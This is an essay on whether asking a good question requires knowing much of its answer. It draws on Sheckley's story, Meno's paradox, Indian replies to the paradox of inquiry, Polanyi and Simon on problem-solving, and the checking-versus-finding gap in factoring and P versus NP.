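# Whether Asking a Good Question Requires Knowing Much of the Answer

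## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Robert Sheckley's *Ask a Foolish Question* (1953) is a science fiction story about travellers who come to question a machine that knows everything. It ends with a general claim: "In order to ask a question you must already know most of the answer." Philosophers had worried about a similar problem since Plato's *Meno*, which contains a puzzle about how anyone can search for what they do not know. Logicians, linguists, psychologists and AI researchers have since studied the problem in their own ways. If Sheckley's claim is true, asking questions is mainly a way to complete knowledge that people have already gained by other means.

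### Answerer and his visitors

In the story, a vanished race built the machine Answerer to serve less sophisticated races. Answerer can answer any valid question and is eager to. Three parties visit him.

In Sheckley's story, Lek and his kind have always gathered a substance called purple into a huge mound, and Lek asks Answerer what the work means. Answerer tells him that the question is meaningless. The narrator adds that Answerer knows what purple is and what the mound is for, but that explanation is part of a larger one, which Lek has not asked about and could not follow.

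Eighteen creatures come next. They live under a "rule of eighteen," by which a nineteenth appears whenever eighteen of them gather. They ask why, and again the answer belongs to a larger question that nobody has asked. They also ask how things can be in other places if there is no distance. There is distance, though not as they imagine it, so Answerer has no answer to that question either.

The last visitors are human. Lingman, an old biologist with a failing heart, asks what life is. Answerer replies that "life" refers to part of a phenomenon that only the whole can explain. Lingman asks what life is a part of, and Answerer rejects that too, because Lingman is still thinking of life from his own limited standpoint. When Lingman's younger partner Morran, a physicist, asks what death is, Answerer says he cannot explain an anthropomorphism. Lingman compares their questions to someone asking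 him why they were born under Scorpio, in conjunction with Saturn. He could not answer in terms of the zodiac, because the zodiac has nothing to do with it.

The builders also barred Answerer from untangling a confused question himself and answering the better one, as any decent teacher can. He may invite his visitors to rephrase, and once he does, but when Morran tells him to answer in his own terms, he replies that he can only answer questions. This restriction matters to the plot because the two men learn from his refusals. Within one conversation they find out that their basic assumptions are wrong and that death, as they think of it, is at best a partial truth. A human expert would carry on from there. Sheckley's ending therefore draws a general lesson from an odd situation, in which the visitors are ignorant and the expert is forbidden to fix their questions, and it isn't obvious how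 much of the failure to blame on the ignorance.

### A question about a letter

A plainer case makes the claim easier to test. Somebody finds an unsigned letter and asks: "Which of eight people wrote this letter?"

*Questions* (Groenendijk and Stokhof, 2011) points out that people use the word "question" for a kind of sentence, for the act of asking, and for the thing asked. Here it means the thing asked. The finder of the letter could ask the same question in French, or by saying "tell me which of the eight wrote this".

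The answer space of a question is the set of its possible answers. The letter question has eight: Anna wrote it, Ben wrote it, Clara wrote it, and so on. Many theorists identify a question with its possible answers, although they disagree about what should count as one. On Groenendijk and Stokhof's account, a question divides all the ways the world might be into non-overlapping cells, one for each complete answer. "Clara wrote it" picks out a single cell. "It wasn't Anna" is only a partial answer, since it removes one cell and leaves seven.

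A presupposition is what must be true for a question to have any correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey article *Questions* traces this definition to the logicians Belnap and Steel. The letter question presupposes that exactly one of the eight people wrote the letter. If a ninth person wrote it, all eight answers are false, and the useful reply is "none of them". Philosophers call this a corrective answer because it denies a presupposition of the question instead of choosing among the possibilities offered.

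Presuppositions also determine how many possible answers a question has. If the finder drops the assumptions that the writer worked alone and is on the list, each of the eight may or may not have worked on the letter, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible answers. One of them, "none of the eight", is a corrective answer to the original question but a direct answer to the looser one.

So the finder knows a fair amount before she asks: that there is a letter, that exactly one of eight people wrote it, who those people are, and what it is to write a letter. She does not know which of them wrote it, and she may not lean towards any of them.

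### Three versions of the claim

Taken literally, Sheckley's sentence applies to every question, and it is false, because the visitors in his story ask several without knowing most of the answers. It is more interesting as a claim about good questions, which can mean at least three things. The strong claim is that asking a good question requires already knowing most of its answer. The recognition claim is that it requires knowing what would count as an answer. The modest claim is that it requires knowing something relevant to the question, such as its presuppositions and concepts.

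The strong claim seems wrong about the finder of the letter, who asks a sensible question when any of eight people could still be the writer. The claim does fit someone who has already compared the handwriting, feels nearly certain that Clara is the writer, and wants confirmation. A defender of the strong claim could reply that the finder also had most of the answer, because she had narrowed the possible writers from everybody alive to eight. This reply has some merit, but it makes "most of the answer" depend on where we start counting, since she has ruled out almost everyone in the world but no one on her list of eight.

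The finder does clearly understand what would count as an answer, such as "Clara wrote it" but not "in March". To tell whether "Clara wrote it" is correct, she also needs a recognition test, a procedure that tells whether a proposed answer is correct without having produced it. For example, she could compare the letter with a sample of Clara's handwriting.

In 1958, the philosopher C. L. Hamblin put the recognition claim in a very strong form when he postulated that knowing what counts as an answer is equivalent to knowing the question. The German article *Hamblins zweites Fragen-Postulat aus inferentialistischer Sicht* (2014) keeps this postulate only in a heavily modified form, where it covers just the propositional content of a question and understanding a question is a matter of degree.

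The letter shows why degrees are needed. Suppose Ben held the pen while Clara dictated. The finder may realise, when she hears this, that she never settled whether "wrote" meant composing the words or putting them on paper. She had asked a reasonable question and knew plenty that was relevant to it, so the modest claim holds in full. The recognition claim holds only in part, because she had only a partial grasp of what would count as an answer.

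*The Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1967) gives a more extreme case, in which a man asks what the meaning of life is but can't say what kind of answer would be relevant. Later he falls in love for the first time and exclaims that he has his answer. The example makes it plausible that a question can be meaningful before the asker has any idea what an answer would look like. But a meaningful question need not be a good one, and it is harder to say whether the man found an answer or merely stopped asking.

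The psychologists Naomi Miyake and Donald Norman tested the modest claim after noticing that, at a computing seminar meant for beginners, the beginners asked few questions and the experts asked many. Their experiment, reported in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (1978), involved 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers. Half of them first had a short training session on a simple text editor. Then all of them read either an easy or a hard version of a manual for a different editor and said aloud every question that came to mind.

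| Average number of questions asked | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| Trained students | 6.5 | 19.1 |

Training sharply reduced the number of questions students asked about the easy manual and somewhat increased the number they asked about the hard one. The difference on the hard manual is small compared with the variation between students, and it becomes convincing only after Miyake and Norman's correction for how talkative each student was on an unrelated task. The pattern fits the modest claim that people need some framework before they can notice what they are missing. But novices still asked about 16 questions each about the hard manual, so a lack of background reduced their questions without stopping them. The experiment counted questions but did not grade them, so it cannot show whose questions were better.

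### What makes a question good

To test these claims, we can call a question good if its presuppositions are true, its answer can be found, and the answer matters. The letter question is good if one of the eight wrote the letter, samples of their handwriting survive, and it matters who wrote it.

The requirements that the answer be findable and that it matter closely resemble the philosopher Lani Watson's account of good questioning. *Educating for Good Questioning* (Watson, 2018) describes a good questioner as someone who acts competently to elicit worthwhile information. Asking a detective's three-year-old daughter whether she has checked a crime scene for fingerprints fails because the child is the wrong source, as does asking the detective what she had for lunch, because the answer is useless to the investigation. Watson does not require the questioner to succeed, since bad luck can defeat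 a skilled one. Similarly, a good question needs an answer that can be found, but it can remain good even if the asker never finds it.

The requirement about presuppositions is more contentious, because philosophers disagree over what the asker has to know about them. Willard-Kyle (2023), in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, argues that people should inquire into a question only if they know that it has a true answer and do not know what that answer is. In one of his examples, a person who has no idea which of the four inner planets is the largest wonders, "Is it Earth or is it Mars?" The answer is Earth, so nothing is wrong with the question, but Willard-Kyle thinks the person had no right to ask it, since for all they knew the answer was Venus.

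The same thing could happen with the letter. Suppose somebody picks eight names out of a directory, asks which of them wrote it, and by luck has included the writer. The presupposition that one of the eight wrote it is true, so the question can be good even though the asker did not know it had an answer. She did know that there was a letter and what writing is, and that is enough for the modest claim, which is weaker than Willard-Kyle's norm.

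Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, thinks the norm is too demanding. Her example is Gertrude, who wonders why Bertrand Russell quit smoking, though he never did. If Gertrude has misleading evidence that he quit, it is sensible for her to look into the matter, and she may well discover her mistake by doing so. Falbo proposes a weaker minimum requirement, that nobody should pursue an inquiry when it is rational for them to be sure that it will not improve their position on the question.

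The two disagree less than they seem to, since neither doubts that Gertrude can end up better informed. Willard-Kyle accepts that questions with false presuppositions can drive good inquiry, but he regards them as mistakes that people learn from. Gertrude's question is not good in the sense used here, because nothing could answer it, but it is still useful because a correction can lead her to a better question. Lingman and Morran made a little progress of this kind when they asked about anthropomorphisms, though hours of further questions got them no closer.

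Falbo's argument rests on the fact that inquirers are limited and fallible. Here, a bounded system is a person or machine that seeks knowledge with limited concepts, memory, time and computation. Lek is short of concepts, and Lingman is short of both concepts and time.

Limits on computation complicate what "know" means in all three claims. Suppose the finder of the letter has handwriting samples from all eight people in a drawer. She has everything she needs to settle the question, but she does not know who wrote the letter until she compares the samples with it. A related gap separates Willard-Kyle's norm from one that Whitcomb and Millson defend, which Falbo also discusses. Whitcomb and Millson require only that the inquirer's knowledge entail that the question has a true answer, whether or not she has worked that out. This difference would disappear for a mind with unlimited computation,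 but a bounded system can have the pieces of an answer without having the answer.

### A different moral

One objection to Sheckley's ending is that the visitors fail because their concepts differ from those of Answerer's builders, not because they know too little. The visitors have different bodies, senses and languages, so they sort the world differently. But the builders also had their own bodies, senses and language, and their concepts must also have picked out some features of the world and left others aside. The questions Answerer accepts are therefore no deeper than the ones he turns away. On this view, the story illustrates that no set of concepts yields the one privileged answer, and Lek fails because his terms and Answerer's do not translate.

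This is hard to sustain within the fiction, because the narrator states flatly that Answerer knows what purple is. It is more serious as a view about real inquiry, where it weakens the idea that a single "great question" underlies all the others. It has little effect on ordinary cases. People who share the concepts of a letter and a writer can ask which of eight people wrote a letter, and answer correctly or incorrectly, without having the final vocabulary for describing the universe. If Lek's terms do fail to translate, he would have to learn some of Answerer's concepts before he could ask about purple in a form that Answerer accepts, whether or not those concepts are better than his own.

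## The paradox of inquiry in Greek and Indian philosophy

Lek's best hope would be to learn some of Answerer's concepts. Plato's *Meno* contains an argument that nobody can search for knowledge of any kind, which would mean that Lek could never begin. Philosophers call this argument Meno's paradox, or the paradox of inquiry. The same puzzle appears in Sanskrit texts that, as far as anyone can tell, were written without any knowledge of Plato.

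### Meno's questions and Socrates' dilemma

In the dialogue, Meno asks Socrates whether virtue is teachable. Socrates replies that he cannot say because he does not know what virtue is. Meno offers several definitions, and Socrates finds fault with them all. Meno complains that talking to Socrates is like touching a torpedo fish, which numbs people with an electric shock. He says he used to make fine speeches about virtue but now cannot say what it is.

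When Socrates suggests that they look for the answer together, Meno asks how Socrates will search for something if he does not know at all what it is. Which of the things he does not know will he look for? And if he finds it, how will he know that it is the thing he did not know? Carpenter and Ganeri (2009), in *Can You Seek The Answer To This Question?*, see two worries here, how to start a search and how to tell that it is over.

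Socrates restates the problem as a dilemma:

1. A person either knows a thing or does not know it.
2. If she knows it, she cannot inquire into it, because she has no need to.
3. If she does not know it, she cannot inquire into it, because she does not know what to look for.
4. So nobody can inquire into anything.

This is broader than Meno's complaint, which concerned only people who do not know. It also does not explicitly mention recognising the answer.

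In *The Possibility of Inquiry*, Fine (2014) tests several meanings of "know" and finds none on which the whole argument is sound. Her analysis applies easily to the person who finds the unsigned letter.

| Meaning of "know" | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|
| Knowing a thing means knowing everything about it | Step 3 is false, because the finder lacks complete knowledge and can still look for what is missing |
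| Knowing a thing means having some idea of it | Step 2 is false, because the finder has some idea of who wrote the letter and can still look for more |
| "Knows" means knowing everything, and "does not know" means having no idea | Steps 2 and 3 are true, but step 1 is false, because the finder is in neither condition |

The dilemma is tempting because readers adopt the last of these readings without noticing. They take "know" to mean knowing completely and "not know" to mean knowing nothing at all, so they overlook hunches, guesses and partial knowledge.

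This point defeats the dilemma, but it does not explain how Meno would recognise the answer. A few hunches about virtue may be enough to start looking but not to tell the right definition from a wrong one. Ebrey (2014) argues in *Meno's Paradox in Context* that Meno was worried about definitions all along. By this stage Socrates has demanded a definition that identifies the one thing that makes all the virtues virtues. He has also said that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know any of its parts, before knowing what it is, so Meno cannot use either kind of knowledge as a clue.

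Ebrey compares this with looking for lost keys. A person who has lost her keys knows what they look like, so she will recognise them when she finds them. If she were looking for her nephew's favourite toy and knew nothing else about it, she could pick it up without realising. "Which of eight people wrote this letter?" is like the search for the keys, while "What is virtue?" is more like the search for the toy.

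### Doubling the square

Socrates answers Meno with a story in which the soul is immortal and learned everything before birth, so that what people call learning is really recollection. To demonstrate this, he calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, and draws a square with sides two feet long and an area of four square feet. He asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be.

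The boy is confident that a square with twice the area needs sides twice as long, or four feet. Socrates draws it, and the boy sees that it contains four copies of the original, so its area is 16 square feet, not 8. He agrees that the right length must be between two and four feet and tries three, which gives an area of 9. When Socrates asks again, the boy says that he does not know. He could not have found the exact length by counting feet or fractions of a foot, because it is √8 feet (about 2.83), and √8 is irrational. Plato may have had this in mind, since Socrates tells the boy that he can point to the line if he would rather not calculate.

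Socrates then adds three squares of the original size to make a larger square, and draws a diagonal across each of the four. The diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. The boy doesn't understand when Socrates asks how big it is, but he follows once Socrates gets him to count halves. Each diagonal cuts a square of four square feet in half, and the tilted square contains four of those halves, which make eight square feet. So the side of a square with twice the area is the diagonal of the original one.

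At the start, the boy speaks Greek, knows that a square has four equal sides, and can multiply small numbers. This is enough for him to understand the question and to test any proposed length by working out the area and checking whether it is eight. He rejects two of his own answers this way. Carpenter and Ganeri think the paradox ultimately depends on whether a person can know what would count as an answer without already knowing the answer. The boy can, since he is able to test his first answers while his beliefs about the solution are still false.

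However, the boy does not ask the question or think of the diagonal. Socrates supplies both, and he already knows the geometry. A defender of the strong claim could say that the only person who asks good questions here is the one who has the answers. Haslanger suggests a reply in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, which is that two people who did not know the solution, or one person thinking alone, could have gone through a similar conversation. This seems right about the opening question, since anyone who has drawn a square can wonder about one twice the size. It is less clearly right about the questions on the diagonal. Two beginners might have tried that line eventually, but Socrates can skip the search because he knows that the line works.

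### Recollection and its rivals

Socrates says the boy now has true opinions but not yet knowledge, which he would gain if people kept asking him the same things in different ways. Nobody ever taught the boy geometry, so Socrates concludes that the boy must be recovering something he knew before he was born.

Recollection is an extreme form of the strong claim, because the inquirer already has the whole answer and only needs to retrieve it. Fine calls this a "matching" requirement, meaning that a person must already know the very thing she is looking for in order to inquire. Under a "stepping-stone" requirement, she only needs to know something relevant, which is close to the modest claim. Recollection is appealing because it explains recognition, as when people see a photograph of someone they had forgotten and know at once who it is. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, later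 drew on the *Meno* for the idea that people have a similar foreknowledge of things they have not yet discovered.

But as Haslanger asks, how did the soul get its knowledge? If it inquired, the paradox applies to that earlier life as well. If it learned some other way, perhaps the boy could have learned that way in Meno's house. He may have reasoned his way to the answer on the spot. Socrates admits that he is not altogether confident about parts of what he has said. He will fight only for the view that people are better and braver if they think they should inquire.

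Fine thinks that true belief is enough to answer the paradox. For Plato, knowing something requires being able to explain why it is true, which the boy cannot do. He still inquires successfully because he has some true beliefs about squares and can reason about them.

Ebrey objects that true beliefs are little use to people who cannot tell which of their beliefs are true. If virtue is knowledge, Meno's true belief that a man called Jeff is virtuous will not help him recognise that definition. A true belief that Jeff is virtuous because Jeff has knowledge would help, but then Meno would already have the definition. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a definition of virtue, but not for the boy, whose beliefs about multiplication let him test possible answers before he has the right one.

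Other scholars emphasize a provisional description of the target. According to Carpenter and Ganeri, Nicholas White holds that an initial description is enough to dissolve the paradox. The boy can know that he is looking for "the square with an area of eight" before he can draw it. Dominic Scott agrees that a description can start a search, but argues that because the description guides the inquirer to her answer, she cannot know that the answer is correct unless she knows that the description is. Scott thinks Plato introduced recollection to supply this missing knowledge. Ebrey replies that someone guided by unconscious knowledge cannot tell that she is, so she has no more reason to trust the result.

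Scott's difficulty does not arise for the eight-foot square, because Socrates stipulates its area, but it does arise for virtue. Someone who looks for whatever makes a person admired will probably find something that fits that description, but it may not be virtue.

Aristotle replied to the paradox in the first chapter of his *Posterior Analytics* by distinguishing senses of "know". His example is a student who knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, then sees a particular figure in a semicircle and realises that it is a triangle. Before this, the student knew in one sense what its angles add up to, because he knew the general rule, but in another sense he did not, because he did not know that this triangle existed. Aristotle thinks learning this would be strange only if the student already knew it in exactly the sense in which he was learning it.

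The finder whose handwriting samples are still in the drawer is in much the same position. Aristotle's distinction between knowing a general rule and knowing its instances works well for this kind of learning, which is common in any bounded system. It helps less when nobody has the general rule yet, and Meno was looking for something more like a rule than an instance of one.

### Three Indian replies

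Śabara, who wrote around 400 CE, raised the puzzle in a commentary on the *Mīmāṃsā-sūtra*, which opens by announcing an inquiry into moral duty. He says that if people know perfectly well what moral duty is, they will not inquire into it, and if they do not, they are even less likely to. The Sanskrit word for inquiry literally means a desire to know, so the puzzle is how anyone can want knowledge they already have or do not know they lack.

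Śabara answers that people already hold conflicting beliefs about duty, and that a person who acts without considering the conflict may come to harm. Inquiry is the attempt to settle the conflict. Carpenter and Ganeri wonder how he can be sure that the people who disagree are talking about the same thing. Part of the answer is that Śabara expects them to have studied the Vedas, the scriptures that prescribe duties, and so to share examples. They roughly agree about which acts are right but disagree about what makes those acts right. If the shared examples are wrong, however, they will mislead everyone.

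Kumārila, who commented on Śabara around 660 CE, made the role of desire more explicit. In Carpenter and Ganeri's reconstruction, a person can want to know something only if she knows that she doesn't know it. The paradox follows when we add the assumption that ignorant people cannot know they are ignorant. In their derivation, KA means "she knows A", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

1. ¬KA → ¬K(¬KA). If she does not know A, she does not know that she does not know it.
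2. K(¬KA) → KA. This is line 1 turned round: if she knows that she does not know A, then she does know A.
3. K(¬KA) → ¬KA. People can know only what is true, so if she knows that she does not know A, then she does not know A.
4. K(¬KA) → (KA & ¬KA). Lines 2 and 3 together yield a contradiction.
5. ¬K(¬KA). So she cannot know that she does not know A.

The argument is valid, so its success depends on line 1, which Carpenter and Ganeri call the opacity of ignorance. Kumārila denies this premise. Learned people interpret the Vedas' statements about duty in competing ways, and someone who hears the rival interpretations and cannot decide between them knows that she is ignorant. The finder of the letter likewise knows that she does not know whether Clara wrote it. Line 1 is much more plausible for possibilities that a person has never considered, which are the subject of formal models of unawareness.

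Carpenter and Ganeri think that Kumārila has partly just moved the problem. His inquirers rely on the Vedas to fix what "duty" refers to, and people inquiring into other things would need some other authority. How would they know which authority to trust without already knowing about the thing they are inquiring into?

In the eighth century, Śaṅkara commented on a text that announces an inquiry into *brahman*, the principle that underlies the cosmos. He looked for a starting point in the word's meaning, deriving it from a verb meaning "to grow" and taking this to show that brahman is eternal and pure. He added that everyone knows that they themselves exist, but people do not know that this self is brahman. They disagree about whether the self is the body, the senses, a stream of momentary thoughts or something else, so there is still much to inquire into.

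Etymology is a poor guide to the nature of things. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for "uncuttable", but physicists have been splitting atoms since the twentieth century. The rest of Śaṅkara's reply is more promising, because many ordinary questions have the same structure. For example, someone who finds a letter can think of "whoever wrote this letter", and may also know Clara by sight, without knowing that Clara wrote it.

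Carpenter and Ganeri object that an inquirer must either stumble on such an identity by luck or see it as soon as she looks properly, and that neither leaves much room for inquiry. But the finder can instead compare the letter with each of the eight samples in turn, which takes work and does not depend on luck.

### Śrīharṣa's case against aiming at the unknown

Carpenter and Ganeri end with Śrīharṣa, a sceptic who wrote around 1100 CE and thought that all such replies fail. One of his arguments relies on a rule that a reply must refer to its topic exactly as the question did. If somebody asks what proof there is of God's existence, the only permissible reply is "proof". Śrīharṣa imagines an objector who calls this prattle, and Carpenter and Ganeri agree that the rule is too strict.

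His better argument is about the beliefs an inquirer starts from. A desire to know has to be about something, and only her present beliefs can determine what. If they are true and complete, she has nothing left to learn. If they are false, she is asking about something that isn't there, like a man who mistakes a shiny shell for silver and asks about the silver. If they are true but incomplete, they don't single out one thing. Carpenter and Ganeri give the example of a person looking for dinner in a foreign city with hardly any idea what sort of restaurant she wants. Wherever she ends up, she can't say it was the place she was looking for all along. A more detailed idea would have narrowed her search, but only to the extent that she already knew the answer.

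This would also defeat the other Indian replies and White's. They rely on conflicting beliefs, scriptural examples, word meanings and provisional descriptions, all of which the inquirer already has, and Śrīharṣa denies that these can direct her to anything beyond their own content. If he is right, people could long for knowledge and hope that a teacher or the world would provide it, but they could not look for it.

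The argument about false beliefs seems weak, because a bystander can give the man a corrective answer, that his silver is a shell, and the man will have learned something. The argument about incomplete beliefs goes wrong because a description can pick out exactly one thing while leaving out most of the facts about it. If the letter had a single author, "the person who wrote this letter" fits only that person, and the finder can still discover the person's name and face, which the description does not mention.

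The hungry traveller, by contrast, has no settled standard for what she wants. Carpenter and Ganeri say that the paradox is most acute when people ask what it would be for something to fall under a concept, as Meno does with virtue and Śabara with duty. Śrīharṣa still has a point here, because if Meno begins with a vague idea of virtue and ends with a precise definition, it may be impossible to say whether he found what he was looking for or changed the subject.

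### Inquiring into what one already knows

The other half of Socrates' dilemma is that nobody can inquire into what she already knows. The boy, however, stopped looking because he thought he knew that a square with twice the area needs sides twice as long. Socrates remarks that he would never have tried to find out until he felt perplexed. His belief was false, so confidence rather than knowledge held him back. Fine quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who similarly says that the investigation is already over for people who think they know. She also mentions the opposite case, a modest person who knows something without realising it. Such a person could sensibly look into it.

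Carpenter and Ganeri argue that someone with complete knowledge can only go through the motions of inquiring. Socrates does something like this in the geometry lesson, when he asks questions for the boy's benefit about things he already knows. They also point out that Śaṅkara treats the two halves of the dilemma differently. He says that people cannot inquire into what they do not know, but when they do know something, he says only that they should not inquire into it.

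Recent epistemologists have debated in similar terms whether people ought to inquire into what they already believe or know. Jane Friedman argues that nobody should inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. Willard-Kyle's norm also rules out inquiry into questions whose answers a person knows. Falbo rejects Friedman's prohibition because people often inquire to confirm what they already believe, as when a woman who remembers locking her door goes back to try the handle.

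A defender of Friedman could say that the woman at the door no longer believes it is locked, or that she is really asking whether she can trust her memory. That will sometimes be true, but it seems forced when she would happily bet that the door is locked and checks only because a burglary would be so bad. People also forget things and miscalculate, so checking again can make a belief more secure even when it was right the first time. Someone trying to remember a name knows it in one sense and is searching for it in another, much as Aristotle said.

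The strong claim fits questions that people ask for confirmation, and if Falbo is right, these can be good questions. But the claim is not true of all good questions. If the boy had thought of Socrates' opening question himself, it would have been a good one, even though his first two beliefs about the answer were wrong.

The modest claim does much better, provided that "know" does not carry Plato's high standard. On Fine's reading, the boy inquires without any knowledge in that sense, but he needs some grasp of squares and areas. Even the ancient sceptics, who on one interpretation claimed to inquire without holding any beliefs, said they used concepts to do it. The recognition claim holds for the boy, who can test any length someone suggests. It is doubtful for Meno, who could start looking for virtue with a few agreed examples but no reliable way to tell when he had found it.

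## How a problem can be known before its solution

The boy in the *Meno* could test any suggested length. Scientists often begin without such a definite test, and Michael Polanyi thought their work could not begin at all unless people knew things they cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Bradie and Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, each rejected his argument in a short reply. They disagreed with Polanyi about what a person must know to have a problem, and much of what they said also applies to questions.

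### Polanyi's case for tacit knowledge

*The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) starts from the commonplace that research succeeds only if its problem is good. Polanyi then asks how anyone can see a good problem, and answers that to see a problem "is to see something that is hidden". A scientist senses that some scattered facts belong together before she understands how. Her problem is good if she is right about this, and original if nobody else can see it. This resembles the requirement that a good question have true presuppositions, since the connection she senses has to exist.

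Polanyi then restates Meno's dilemma. Either you know what you are looking for, and there is no problem, or you do not, and you cannot expect to find anything. Hardly anyone has accepted recollection as the solution, and Polanyi says that nobody has offered another. Yet people have been solving hard problems for thousands of years. His argument is roughly this:

1. If people could clearly state everything they know, they could not know a problem or look for its solution.
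2. People do know problems, and they solve them.
3. So people know some things that they cannot state.

Polanyi calls this tacit knowledge. Most people, for example, can pick a friend out of a crowd but could not describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do it. He thought that tacit knowledge gives a scientist an inkling of the solution, and that a growing sense of coherence guides her towards it. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) adds that no rules can account for how people find a good idea for starting an inquiry.

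This is a milder version of recollection, in which the scientist starts with only part of the answer. If Polanyi is right, the strong claim is at least partly true of her.

### Having a test without having the answer

Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, argues that the dilemma can be refuted without appealing to tacit knowledge. The dilemma assumes that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and Bradie uses an example to argue that this premise is false. Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, agrees with the refutation but complains that Bradie does not explain how the example works or why the premise is generally false.

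Simon argues that a person can know what she is looking for by having a test to recognize it, even if she doesn't yet have anything that passes. If she also has a way to generate candidates, she can produce them one at a time, test each, and stop when one passes. Computer scientists call this method generate and test. It can be entirely explicit, since a programmer could write down both procedures for a computer to carry out.

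Simon had made the same point less formally in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which distinguishes two ways of describing a thing. A state description gives its properties, as when a circle is defined as all the points at the same distance from a centre. A process description gives a way to produce it, such as fixing one arm of a compass and rotating the other. Posing a problem means giving a state description of the solution, and solving it means finding a process that produces something that fits the description. The solver recognises her solution, though she has never seen it before, because it fits the description she started with.

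The person who found the unsigned letter has both of Simon's ingredients. Her list of eight names generates the candidates, and comparing handwriting tests them. *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery* treats testers and generators as different kinds of knowledge, and programs that discover mathematics often need generators because they learn from examples. A person can easily have one without the other. A diner, for example, may be able to tell a good soup from a bad one without knowing how to make either.

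Simon's reply refutes the first step of Polanyi's argument, at least for problems with an explicit test for a solution. It does not show that scientists never use tacit knowledge. Polanyi could still say that most original research begins without such a test, or that generating candidates would take too long without a hunch to narrow the search.

### Finding the factors of a number

An example helps in assessing the second of these objections. Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. She knows exactly what would count as an answer and can check any pair with one multiplication.

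She can divide 8,051 by each whole number in turn, starting with 2. One of the two factors must be no larger than the square root of 8,051, about 89.7, so she has at most 88 numbers to try. The 82nd is 83, which goes into 8,051 exactly 97 times, and she confirms this by multiplying 83 by 97. During the first 81 attempts, she knew what condition the factors had to meet but not which numbers met it.

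The method works for a product of any size, but the number of candidates soon becomes impractically large as the product grows. The table assumes that the two factors are about equally long and that the person checking them uses long multiplication, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other.

| Digits in the product | Candidates up to its square root | Single-digit multiplications to check the answer |
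|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 10² | 4 |
| 20 | about 10¹⁰ | 100 |
| 100 | about 10⁵⁰ | 2,500 |
| 270 | about 10¹³⁵ | 18,225 |

A computer that tried a billion candidates a second would finish the list for a 20-digit product in about ten seconds. For a 100-digit product, it would need around 3 × 10³³ years. So a test and a generator are enough in principle, but a system with limited resources also needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try first.

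One heuristic for factoring goes back to the mathematician Pierre de Fermat. Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), writing a number as the difference of two squares gives a pair of its factors. For 8,051, the first attempt succeeds. The first square above it is 90², or 8,100, and the difference is 49, or 7². The factors are therefore 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97.

Fermat's method is quick here because the two factors are close together. For 8,049, which is 3 × 2,683, it takes 1,254 attempts, while dividing by 2, 3, 4 and so on finds a factor on the second. A heuristic is a guess about where the answer lies, so a person who guesses well may already know something about the answer, as a defender of the strong claim could argue. But that knowledge helps her answer the question, and she could have asked it just as well before she had heard of Fermat.

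*The Architecture of Complexity* illustrates a different kind of help with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings, which makes 100¹⁰ combinations. A burglar trying them blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts on average.

The clicks suggest an alternative to Polanyi's account of how scientists feel their way towards a discovery. Simon thought that searchers decide what to try next using feedback from earlier attempts and experience with similar problems. On this view, a scientist who feels that she is getting warmer is responding to partial successes, and she need not have started with any foreknowledge of the solution. This seems right about the safe, though nobody has shown that all scientific hunches work like that. Some problems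 also give no such feedback. Dividing 8,051 by 82 leaves a remainder of 15, which gives no hint that 83 divides it exactly.

### Checking, finding and P versus NP

The difference between checking an answer and finding one is the subject of a famous open problem in computer science, P versus NP. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains it by how the number of steps a computer needs grows with the size n of the problem. Growth like n or n² counts as efficient, and growth like 2ⁿ does not. P is roughly the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently. NP is the class of problems for which it can efficiently check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P.

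In a 1956 letter that Aaronson discusses, the logician Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer could check all 2ⁿ strings of n binary symbols for a valid proof, but for n = 1,000 the stars would burn out long before it finished. Gödel wrote that if there were a fast method, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Aaronson compares P = NP to a world in which anyone who can appreciate a great symphony can also compose one.

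He adds that practically all complexity theorists assume P ≠ NP. In November 2026 an AI model at Anthropic produced a computer-checked proof of an algebraic counterpart of that conjecture, but P versus NP itself remains unresolved, according to the paper as quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. AI also recently found a method for solving 3-SAT, a standard family of hard puzzles, that is much faster than many researchers had thought possible, though still not efficient. The proof-checking program Lean verified the result. According to *Another AI Breakthrough*, the computer scientist Ryan Williams thinks his colleagues should now give more weight to the possibility that P = NP.

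Factoring is in NP, so it would be in P if P = NP. It might be in P even if P ≠ NP, since nobody has proved that it is one of the hard problems. At present, finding factors takes far longer than checking them. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that in September 2026 Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number (270 decimal digits) with software that Anthropic's Claude had helped him adapt. The computation took ten days and would have taken a single graphics processor about 30 years. Any laptop can check the result by multiplying the factors together, which takes well under a second.

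If P = NP, anyone with an efficient test for recognizing an answer could in principle turn it into an efficient way of finding one. The recognition claim and the strong claim would then be much closer together for these problems. However, a method that is "efficient" in this sense can still be too slow for a bounded system to use. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* describes a hypothetical factoring method that takes n¹⁰ steps, where n is the length of the number in bits. The number of steps grows slowly enough for the method to count as efficient, but for the 2,048-bit numbers that protect much internet traffic it would take about 1.3 × 10³³ steps, or 41 million years at a billion billion steps a second.

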